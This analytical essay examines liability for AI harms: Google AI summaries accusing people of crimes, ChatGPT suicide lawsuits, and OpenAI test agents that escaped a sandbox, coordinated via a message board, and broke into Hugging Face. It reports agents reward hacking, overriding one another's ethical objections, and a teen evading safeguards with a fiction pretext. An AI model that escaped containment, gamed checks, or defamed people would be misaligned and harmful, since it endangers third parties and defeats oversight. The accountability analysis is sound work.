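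Starbuck first complained in December 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee who corresponded with him wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help, failed and resigned. He sued Google in October 2025. He had sued Meta over similar falsehoods that April, settled in August and then become an adviser to Meta on AI bias. A Google spokesman said that Starbuck's claims mostly concerned Bard hallucinations "that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land. But the complaint lists 22 false statements, including accusations of rape, stalking and a shooting, and dates all of them between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Google's legal department had received two letters from Starbuck before the first of these statements.

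On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had relied on *Walters*, but she distinguished that case. The Georgia court had ruled on evidence, including evidence of what warnings Riehl saw, while Adams had no evidence yet. Starbuck also alleged that Google had received notice and done nothing, which Walters could not say of OpenAI. Adams held that the letters might help to prove actual malice, although she had not seen them and did not know which falsehoods they mentioned.

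This was a modest victory, because at that stage a Delaware plaintiff need only show that success is possible. Walters had also survived a motion to dismiss before he lost. Some of Starbuck's evidence is poor. He alleges that Google's AI generated admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him and of having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to disbelieve all of the AI's output about him but believe its output about itself. The judge could not resolve that without evidence, but the objection is sensible, because a model that fabricates crimes can also fabricate an admission.

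Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and then worked as a prison informant against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, in exchange for a pardon. His complaint alleges that in May and June 2025, AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain this claim. The system may have confused him with Hall. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that he complained three times and that Google allegedly apologised each time, blaming errors by its AI.

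One of those summaries said he was in prison in Butner, North Carolina, without parole. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint alleges that an Overview made the same statement on 15 June 2026, almost a year later. The complaint also objects to later summaries that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Those descriptions are closer to his history, though he denies ever selling guns. Google had not answered the new allegations by mid-October, and no court has tested them.

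If Keene is right about the Butner statement, hallucination explains its first appearance much better than its second, because by then Google knew which man, search and false sentence were involved and could foresee the failure. Fixing one sentence doesn't prevent the next, and Starbuck's 22 statements differ so much that a filter for one would have missed most of the others. But Google could switch off AI summaries for searches about a person who has shown that the summaries defame him. The ordinary links would remain, so the public would lose far less than if a chatbot refused to discuss him.

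### What a disclaimer does for the person defamed

In both American cases, Google has also cited its disclaimers in its defense. In Keene's case, it argued that AI Overviews carry a notice that they "may include mistakes" and are only starting points for research. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin declined to consider the notice at that stage. Keene's complaint and exhibits did not include one, and Keene maintained that his lawyer's test searches had shown none, so whether it had appeared was a factual dispute for later in the case. Durkin also thought Google's position was very different from OpenAI's in *Walters*, where Riehl had deliberately used a chatbot to produce a summary and had received many signs that it was unreliable. Somebody who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is looking for a fact and could take a summary with a citation as factual.

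Disclaimers matter in defamation law because a statement harms a person's reputation only if readers believe it. A warning that leads every reader to disbelieve or check an accusation also protects the accused. Walters was more or less protected in this way, but Riehl was an unusual reader because he already had the real complaint and inside knowledge of the foundation.

A general warning doesn't tell most people which sentence is false, and a user who has seen a hundred correct answers under the same notice has little reason to question the next one. Suppose that 2.8 million people saw falsehoods about Starbuck, an assumption generous to him. Even if the disclaimer made 99 per cent of them sceptical, about 28,000 would still have believed what they read. Holmen feared this kind of reader, who thinks that "there is no smoke without fire".

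A user who reads the warning also can't accept the risk on behalf of the person the answer is about, who gains nothing from the conversation and usually doesn't know it took place.

Disclaimers may also become less effective as the products improve. The media-law blog Inforrm argues that people who come to trust AI will stop checking it despite the disclaimers, so a court may find it harder to hold that a reasonable user would not have believed the output.

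On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich rejected a version of the argument when it issued an injunction against Google over AI Overviews that had linked two local publishers to scams. Google argued that users largely know AI-generated information to be unreliable and can follow the links to check it. The court answered that the summaries made complete statements of their own, with no hint that they might be unreliable, and that Google was undercutting its own product by describing it as largely untrustworthy (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

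The court also said that Google could guard against errors by comparing each summary with the pages it was based on. That would not catch every error, since the comparison might itself need a fallible model, but it addresses the mistake that both the publishers and Keene describe, an accusation that doesn't appear in the source. Google said that it would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors". Seven months earlier it had told Blackburn that such errors were common to all large language models. Both statements can be true, but narrow errors are harder to excuse than universal ones because they are easier to fix.

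The publishers could not sue the websites that Google had summarised, because those websites had never accused them of anything. The court gave this as a reason for holding Google directly responsible.

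## ChatGPT and the suicide lawsuits: safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, at first for homework, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their lawyers at Edelson PC allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a note. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true or whether OpenAI is liable.

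On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a blog post about users in crisis. The company admitted in unusually specific terms that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI described this as a technical problem it was working on, and the Raines' lawyers presented the admission as evidence.

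### Why long conversations are harder

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. If someone opens with a question about suicide, the conversation closely resembles the examples from which the model learned to decline and suggest help. After several hundred messages, the reply also has to fit a long history of confidences, jokes and the model's own earlier answers, and developers probably have far fewer training examples of such long conversations. This explanation is partly conjecture because OpenAI didn't give a cause in its post, but it fits what Microsoft said in 2023 about Bing's long sessions.

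The warning signs may also be spread across many messages. The NBC News story *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that, according to Adam's parents, he got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". Novelists do ask such questions, but someone who had read the previous month's messages would probably not have believed him. A model that gives most weight to the latest message might respond as if the explanation were true.

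OpenAI also used classifiers as a second safeguard. These are separate programs that check content and can block it. OpenAI conceded that they sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were.

The best public measure of the weakness comes from a technical document that OpenAI released with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Edelson PC reports that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100 per cent on single-question tests of requests for self-harm instructions and 73.5 per cent on tests with several rounds of conversation. The tests may have differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. But a developer that tests only single questions could easily miss a failure that appears later in a conversation.

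### How the admission becomes notice

The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI knew its safeguards weakened in ordinary use and kept marketing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers. The Raines are suing over both the design and the lack of a warning. Their lawyers say California law requires a manufacturer to warn consumers of dangers that were known or knowable when it distributed the product.

The fact that a problem is unsolved is a poor excuse for not warning people about it. OpenAI may have been unable to make its safeguards hold for a thousand messages, but it could have told parents that they might fail. Showing that it understood the problem only makes its failure to warn them harder to explain.

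The Raines need to show that OpenAI had notice of the weakness before Adam died, but the company published its admission four and a half months after his death. It wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness, without saying when. The lawyers acknowledge that OpenAI may have found out during testing or in the months after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. If it learned in June 2025, the post proves little about what it should have done in April. Internal test results and emails could show when OpenAI found out.

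The lawyers also allege that OpenAI hid the flaw until their lawsuit exposed it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the test scores they rely on, which OpenAI had published 19 days before they sued. Publishing the scores in a table in a technical document was a very poor way to warn parents, but it wasn't concealment.

OpenAI had other reasons to expect trouble. In October 2024, two law firms filed what they call the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, over the chatbot service Character.AI. They mention the suit in the petition that led to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). After that suit, OpenAI should have known that teenagers confided in chatbots, even if it disputed the family's claims.

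The admission is stronger evidence in cases about later deaths. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, nearly eight months after the post. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI can't claim it was unaware of the general weakness by then. But in a statement released by Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing the family, his father describes "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months". The problem may therefore not have been a safeguard that weakens in long conversations.

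The father also said the family had "felt that our son is totally safe", according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A company blog post can prove that the company knew about a danger even if the people who needed the warning never read it.

### A weakness or a decision?

The Raines' lawyers agree with OpenAI that safeguards weaken in long conversations, but they call this explanation "a distraction" from the company's decision to change ChatGPT's rules. They also say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, even in a first exchange, which would mean that conversation length can't be the whole explanation.

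OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content with a phrase such as "I can't answer that." In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI also moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations.

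The lawyers describe this as the removal of a ban on discussing suicide. That somewhat overstates the old rule, which covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm and didn't obviously apply to a teenager saying that he felt suicidal. Staying in the conversation is also defensible, since a person in crisis may take a flat refusal as another rejection. Under the 2025 rules, ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm". If it did what the Raines allege, it departed from OpenAI's written intentions, which is misalignment in the ordinary sense.

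But the two explanations can both be true, and together they are worse for OpenAI than either alone. A rule against quitting tends to make conversations longer, and OpenAI itself says its safeguards are least reliable in long conversations. If OpenAI knew of this weakness when it wrote or kept the rule, it chose to rely on the safeguards where they were least likely to work.

### OpenAI's answer in court

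OpenAI gave a different kind of explanation when it answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It argued that Adam's death was "not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it and that people around him had ignored his cries for help.

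Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the filing's list of possible causes, which includes "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use". OpenAI also relied on its terms of use. NBC News reported that these forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, forbid bypassing its protections, and require users to accept that they use it "at your sole risk". Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

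Defence lawyers often list every defence they might need, so the word "unforeseeable" may not mean much. Taken literally, it is hard to believe, because OpenAI had written in August that it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to people who say they want to hurt themselves. A contract term is also unlikely to deter someone considering suicide.

The hundred referrals are a much better point. They suggest that the safeguards worked many times, and they may matter a great deal to a jury deciding what caused the death. But they also fit the weakness OpenAI had described, in which ChatGPT offers a hotline and later gives an answer it shouldn't. We can't judge how bad those other answers were by counting the good ones. Adam's history makes other causes more plausible, but it also counts against OpenAI, which knows about it because he told ChatGPT.

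OpenAI's public statement that day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), mentioned its safeguards but not that they could weaken. The company objected that the original complaint had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December, OpenAI reported that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. The full transcripts could show whether ChatGPT's answers got worse as the conversations went on.

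### What could have interrupted the conversations

According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The family alleges that OpenAI did not respond by ending the conversation, telling his parents or passing him to a person. Their lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refused some other requests outright, such as those for copyrighted material.

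Acting on every flag would be impractical. The lawyers say the system is up to 99.8 per cent accurate, and OpenAI claimed over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If each user sent one message a week and the system misjudged 0.2 per cent of the messages, it would make 1.4 million mistakes a week. But hundreds of flags on one teenager's account are a far stronger signal than a single flag, and a company could reserve human review for such accounts.

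OpenAI already had a small team of human reviewers who read conversations when it detected a user planning to harm others, and who could ban the account or contact the police. OpenAI didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Privacy is a serious consideration, especially for adults, who might stop confiding in anyone if they expected the police to come, but it is a weaker reason for not alerting the parents of a 16-year-old.

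OpenAI also had options between continuing a conversation and ending it. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by stating that it isn't human, that it can't provide the support the user needs, and that the user should contact a trusted person or a crisis line. Microsoft had shown in 2023 that a company can cap the length of a chat. A low cap would annoy people writing a novel or a computer program, but OpenAI could have applied one only after repeated flags.

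OpenAI could have limited teenagers' use of GPT-4o by checking ages or giving parents control of their accounts before it let them talk to the model for hours. The Raines also say OpenAI should have delayed the launch, and their lawyers quote its preparedness team as later admitting that testing was "squeezed". A delay would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to test long conversations. The risk fell on users, some of them children, who didn't know the safeguards could weaken.

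### Repairs and relaxed restrictions

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and in October described further changes, including more links to crisis hotlines and a system that sends sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October, made with the help of more than 170 mental-health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. The Decoder reported the company's estimate that the model was now over 95 per cent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations.

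These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they don't prove that the company could have achieved the same results before April 2025. Still, OpenAI made a large improvement within six weeks of its admission, so fixing much of the problem evidently didn't require solving alignment. Parental controls had even less to do with alignment. The Raines' lawyers dismissed them as superficial because parents have to find and activate them, and noted that a Washington Post reporter got around them within minutes.

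On 14 October Altman announced on X that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that the company had made it "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. Now that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues", he said, it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". A new version would let people choose a personality more like the one they had enjoyed in GPT-4o, and in December verified adults would be able to access erotica.

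Altman claimed only that OpenAI had mitigated the danger, and the update eleven days earlier gave him some support. He was also right that restrictions make ChatGPT less useful. But his post makes it harder to describe the danger as a fixed property of the technology, because OpenAI could evidently make ChatGPT more cautious when it wanted to, and it decided how much usefulness to give up. The public couldn't check his reassurance at the time, because OpenAI didn't publish the figures for the update until almost two weeks later.

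In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI described tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify. In May 2026 it reported on "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one chat to another. The summaries improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39 per cent on the default model of the time, and users showed no meaningful preference for ordinary answers written without them. OpenAI still called recognising such risks "a difficult, long-term challenge", seven months after Altman's announcement.

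### The cases in late 2026

Other families and users also sued after the Raines. In November 2025 the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, sued over similar features of GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). On 3 February 2026 a California Superior Court judge ordered twelve cases to be coordinated, over the Raines' opposition, and paused all of them, including any dispute over whether the complaints were legally adequate. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that the litigation could last for years.

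By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. There had apparently been no ruling yet on whether ChatGPT's design was defective or whether OpenAI had breached a duty to warn. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families that day as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

Rulings in other cases leave the question open. In April 2026 a federal judge decided only that a related suit over a murder-suicide could continue alongside a state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The nearest precedent is probably a federal judge's refusal to dismiss the Character.AI suit, which Tech Justice Law welcomed as a warning to the industry. That ruling, like the one in Starbuck's case against Google, didn't decide whether the allegations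 were true.

The San Francisco Focal reported that OpenAI contends ChatGPT is a service and not a product. If the court agrees, the families lose their strict-liability claims and have to prove negligence. OpenAI could then argue that it took reasonable care over a problem nobody had solved.

State governments have begun to use OpenAI's statements against it. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states sued in October, mainly alleging that OpenAI had made unfounded claims of safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October complaints also cite the company's admissions about a different failure, its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

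## The Hugging Face break-in: misaligned models or missing safeguards

The break-in that those states cite took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents running on two of the models escaped from the test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Members of the public were using the product in the earlier cases, but here OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the only user, so it could not attribute the incident to anyone else's prompts.

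### From the first notes to the break-in

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a security flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and turned off some of its usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to hack scores badly whatever its abilities. The agents had no direct internet access but could download approved software through an internal service. They escaped by exploiting flaws in that service, and broke into Hugging Face using login credentials that users had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software.

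On 26 August OpenAI published the sequence of events in a blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and in OpenAI's longer technical report:

- **May.** From 12 May, agents in training left notes for one another in the download service, which became a message board. By 26 May some had reached the internet. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw some of the forbidden internet access.
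- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- **5 July.** The agents' activity had crashed the service the night before. OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of it, took it offline and blocked the routes it knew about.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
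- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board.
- **11–13 July.** Agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in.
- **19–21 July.** An alarm about OpenAI's own systems led it to start stopping the tests. On 20 July it connected its agents to the break-in, and the next day it told the public.
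- **23–29 July.** OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack, and found and shut down one last copy on 29 July.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a worried customer that wanted to know whether its own data were safe.

The decision to restart on 7 July is the hardest to defend. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. That may excuse the leaders, but it does little to excuse the company, because companies generally learn things through their employees, and other employees had known about the board since May.

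### Reward hacking

OpenAI's explanation for this behavior begins with reward hacking, which means getting a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. The software developer Simon Willison described the kind of training involved as giving a model a goal and having it take any steps necessary to reach it. If the automatic check covers only the answer, a model that steals the answer gets the same reward as one that works it out.

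OpenAI's blog post describes a decade-old example of the problem, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. In a newer, more elaborate example, OpenAI asked an agent during training to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test setup, accessed the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward, so training reinforced the method. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model and found that this sort of probing had become more common as the run went on.

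Impossible tasks made the incident worse. The message board began when agents needed files that they had no permitted way to get, which OpenAI had not intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. OpenAI had also let some agents work for far longer than its public products permit, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in.

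The break-in was also pointless. Most of the agents already had the right flag, which they had worked out from code published online. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checks whether the agent used the intended flaw, and they hoped to pass that check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it.

OpenAI has a reasonable claim that reward hacking is unsolved. It says that it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen, but that some slip through, and that hacks are hard to tell from acceptable solutions because people often want a clever shortcut. The problem was also very well known. *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying that recent models cheat more than earlier ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the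 two models in the break-in, tried to cheat so often that METR couldn't confidently measure its abilities.

### What OpenAI admitted

In the blog post, OpenAI called the agents' behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It said that without proper safeguards, such agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". It also wrote that "this incident should never have occurred", a plainer admission than any company made in the earlier cases.

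OpenAI itself supplied much of the evidence against its excuse. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that the rate of such attacks "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI also monitors many of its models by having another system read their chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts, but it had not switched this monitoring on for the tests in question. If the monitoring system OpenAI used in August had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

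Both figures come from OpenAI and call for some caution. "Can drop" may describe a good case rather than a typical one, and OpenAI describes a similar result for Codex, its coding agent, as preliminary in the technical report. The August monitor probably benefits from what OpenAI learned in July. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI let the run continue after getting an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

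OpenAI could not have tested its models' hacking with every public safeguard in place, because a filter that blocks hacking would have ruined the test. But the test's purpose doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the agents, since a monitor that reads their notes wouldn't have changed their scores. OpenAI now requires such a monitor for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

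OpenAI also wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report that they "could have". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the difference in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. Two drafters may just have chosen different words on the same day. Still, by writing "could", OpenAI admitted only that it had an opportunity to respond earlier, not that it ought to have.

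### The argument against "rogue" and "misaligned"

Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar think OpenAI's vocabulary is part of the problem. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, a report published at Princeton University in 2026, they argue that words like "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" suggest a machine with intentions of its own, when people at OpenAI set the goals and the limits. They propose the term "AI model hazards" instead, meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

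Their main evidence is the timeline, in which they count 64 days between 26 May, when an OpenAI team first saw something wrong, and 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last copy of the model. In their account, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and 700 agents took part in the intrusion. They describe the June alarm as "overridden" and stress that OpenAI chose to restart the tests in July. They argue that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved "risk building the company's defense for it".

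Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a similar case in the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She calls the story of rogue machines a "convenient framing" that absolves OpenAI while making its products look extremely powerful. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never really sealed because the agents could reach a download service. By contrast, nuclear plants, where she used to audit systems, often have no physical connection to the internet. The legal scholar Kate Klonick argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

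This reading explains the 64 days very well, but some of its claims go too far. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI tried to control them on 5 and 6 July by closing the routes it knew about, but within two days they had found others. Turning them off worked, and OpenAI could have done that at any time. Khlaaf says that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. That is plausible for this incident, since agents on a computer with no outside connection can't break into Hugging Face, but many useful agents need some connection.

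People did make every decision about training, but that doesn't explain why some agents broke into another company and others refused to. Someone who wants to prevent the next incident needs to know that too.

### The argument that the models really were misaligned

In *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander goes through the reasons for calm: OpenAI had turned off some guardrails, it may have botched the test environment, and AIs have cheated on tests for years. He still thinks anyone who plays the incident down as something other than a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point.

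The agents' own notes support him, because the limits were evidently clear enough for some agents to state them and for a few to respect them. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution. Another stopped because "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but resumed when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Some agents left the message board, and one of them called what it saw there "clearly unethical".

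Others think the agents were only carrying out their assigned task. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan that the model "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal" of completing the assessment, though it chose an unexpected route. One LessWrong contributor goes further, arguing in *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned more about the model's hacking ability from the break-in than it would have from a correct answer, and that a model that held back because it knew it was being tested would almost be hiding its ability.

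That argument doesn't fit what the agents knew. They had read that a proper solution had to use the intended flaw, and they were looking for a way to pass the check without finding one. OpenAI also had a specific intention that its system departed from, which was for the agents to solve the set problem inside the sandbox. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point still helps in judging how bad the misalignment was. Agents that cheat to reach the goal they were given are less alarming than agents that secretly pursue a different one, and he saw no sign that these agents were doing that.

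The incident is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI's best alignment methods work. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it was running with lighter instructions than the public versions get. OpenAI may have tried hard to align it, or may not have done so yet.

Some independent evidence exists, but it covers the agents' conduct more closely than OpenAI's. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at 7–13 July. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, they did not assess how good the safeguards were or how well OpenAI had investigated. The public therefore still depends largely on what OpenAI chose to write about its own conduct.

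### Does OpenAI admit too little?

Mowshowitz accepts that the models were misaligned and complains that OpenAI doesn't take this seriously enough. He thinks OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic", something it can fix with better sandboxes, more monitoring and a patch for each form of cheating.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events were impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Mowshowitz's best argument is that all of these will happen again, so an alignment plan "must survive continuous prosaic errors". Large training sets will always contain some broken tasks. Developers make models persistent because persistent models are more useful, and they increasingly want agents to work together.

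He also thinks OpenAI confuses suppressing a behavior with removing the tendency behind it. Instructions that make a model attack other systems a hundred times less often are valuable, but the model may still have the tendency when someone leaves them out, as someone did in July.

OpenAI says it is training models to stop safely when a task is broken, and that it is looking for general techniques because future incidents may not resemble this one. Mowshowitz said its plan for evaluating models was better than he had expected. He would prefer an approach closer to that of Anthropic, a rival developer, which relies more on giving a model good character than on targeting particular behaviours, but he says only that it "might" work. Nobody seems to have a more fundamental solution yet. Anthropic and Meta have both said since July that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according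 to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

His criticism doesn't support OpenAI's excuse. If cheating is a deep tendency that no patch will remove, a developer has even more reason to monitor several hundred agents when it gives them a test that some of them can't pass.

### Cause and responsibility

Nguyen and colleagues are mostly answering a different question from Alexander. He wants to know why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and they want to know why OpenAI let it happen. A zoo can be to blame for an open gate even though it was the tiger that bit someone, and nobody expects the zoo to have cured tigers of biting first. (The comparison is generous to OpenAI, which also trained the tiger.)

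Misaligned models and missing safeguards can both explain the break-in. In July, Mowshowitz called the incident a total failure of alignment training and also of infrastructure and supervision, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. OpenAI's account also lists both misalignment and missing safeguards as factors.

The first answer can't replace the second because, as with Finney and the hot tap, it matters which act is being excused. "No human directed" the agents to Hugging Face, as far as anyone has shown. But humans at OpenAI decided to run the tests without the monitor, to continue after the June alarm and to restart in July, and none of those decisions depended on a solution to alignment.

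The excuse might work better in a criminal court. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert and hacker, pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence is knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A misaligned model is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI meant to do it, but a poor one to the charge that OpenAI was careless. To show carelessness, a prosecutor or plaintiff would look at the days before the attack.

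Nguyen and colleagues may therefore worry too much about investigators who study the model. The agents' notes are embarrassing for OpenAI because they are so explicit that anyone who had read them in time would have known what was going on.

### What employees had seen and said

An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the break-in looked like a warning shot to outsiders, but that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee said that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that staff patched the holes each time, but could not patch everything a creative AI might try. The employee also said that OpenAI was "nowhere near" solving misalignment. Unsolved misalignment would be a fair defence of any single escape, but the employee's account also shows that OpenAI had reason to expect another.

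The think tank CNAS (2026) also reported that employees had been coming forward about other worrying incidents. Some warnings were apparently more specific. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that OpenAI was told its training approach could lead to something like this. Those reports are second-hand, and a general warning that models might misbehave is less damaging than a memo about this test would be. The best evidence is still OpenAI's admission that a team saw the message board in May. Mowshowitz considers the failure to tell senior people about it the worst failure of all, and it's hard to disagree.

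OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs. It has promised clearer rules about when to report such signs and who can stop a run. For the most severe alarms, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June run if OpenAI had classed the alarm as most severe.

OpenAI has since fired three researchers who, according to Nguyen and colleagues, had raised alarms about its internal processes. Nguyen and colleagues call the firings "telling". They may be, but that depends on what the researchers had warned about, when they did so, and why OpenAI fired them. An employer can have other reasons for dismissing someone, and we can't infer from a firing after the incident what the company knew before it.

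### The four questions

OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of failure. By 7 July it knew that agents in the same test had escaped their limits and taken over one of its services, which was reason enough to suspect that they might try again. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the failure "an unprecedented incident", and in some respects it was. OpenAI knows of no earlier case in which a group of agents attacked anyone without authorisation, and nobody could have predicted the exact flaws the agents would find.

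(Agents had even used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated training. OpenAI found no link to the later attack, and it may not have discovered this until its investigation.)

Safeguards were available, and OpenAI was already using several of them elsewhere. Zack Korman, who runs a company that sells oversight of AI agents, told Booth that it was "irresponsible" not to watch a hacking test closely. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but OpenAI's figures support him. OpenAI says that its stricter controls have slowed its research, and monitoring every test takes computing power. But those are ordinary drawbacks for a business, while going without the safeguards put other people's servers at risk.

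Delay would have been easier here than in any of the earlier cases. No customers were waiting for the research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. OpenAI could have kept the tests off for another week in July, removed the tasks that no model had ever solved, or given the agents less time. It does have a good reason to test, since a developer that doesn't know how well its models hack can't decide which protections they need. But that is a reason to test safely, and it would have applied equally to a test in August.

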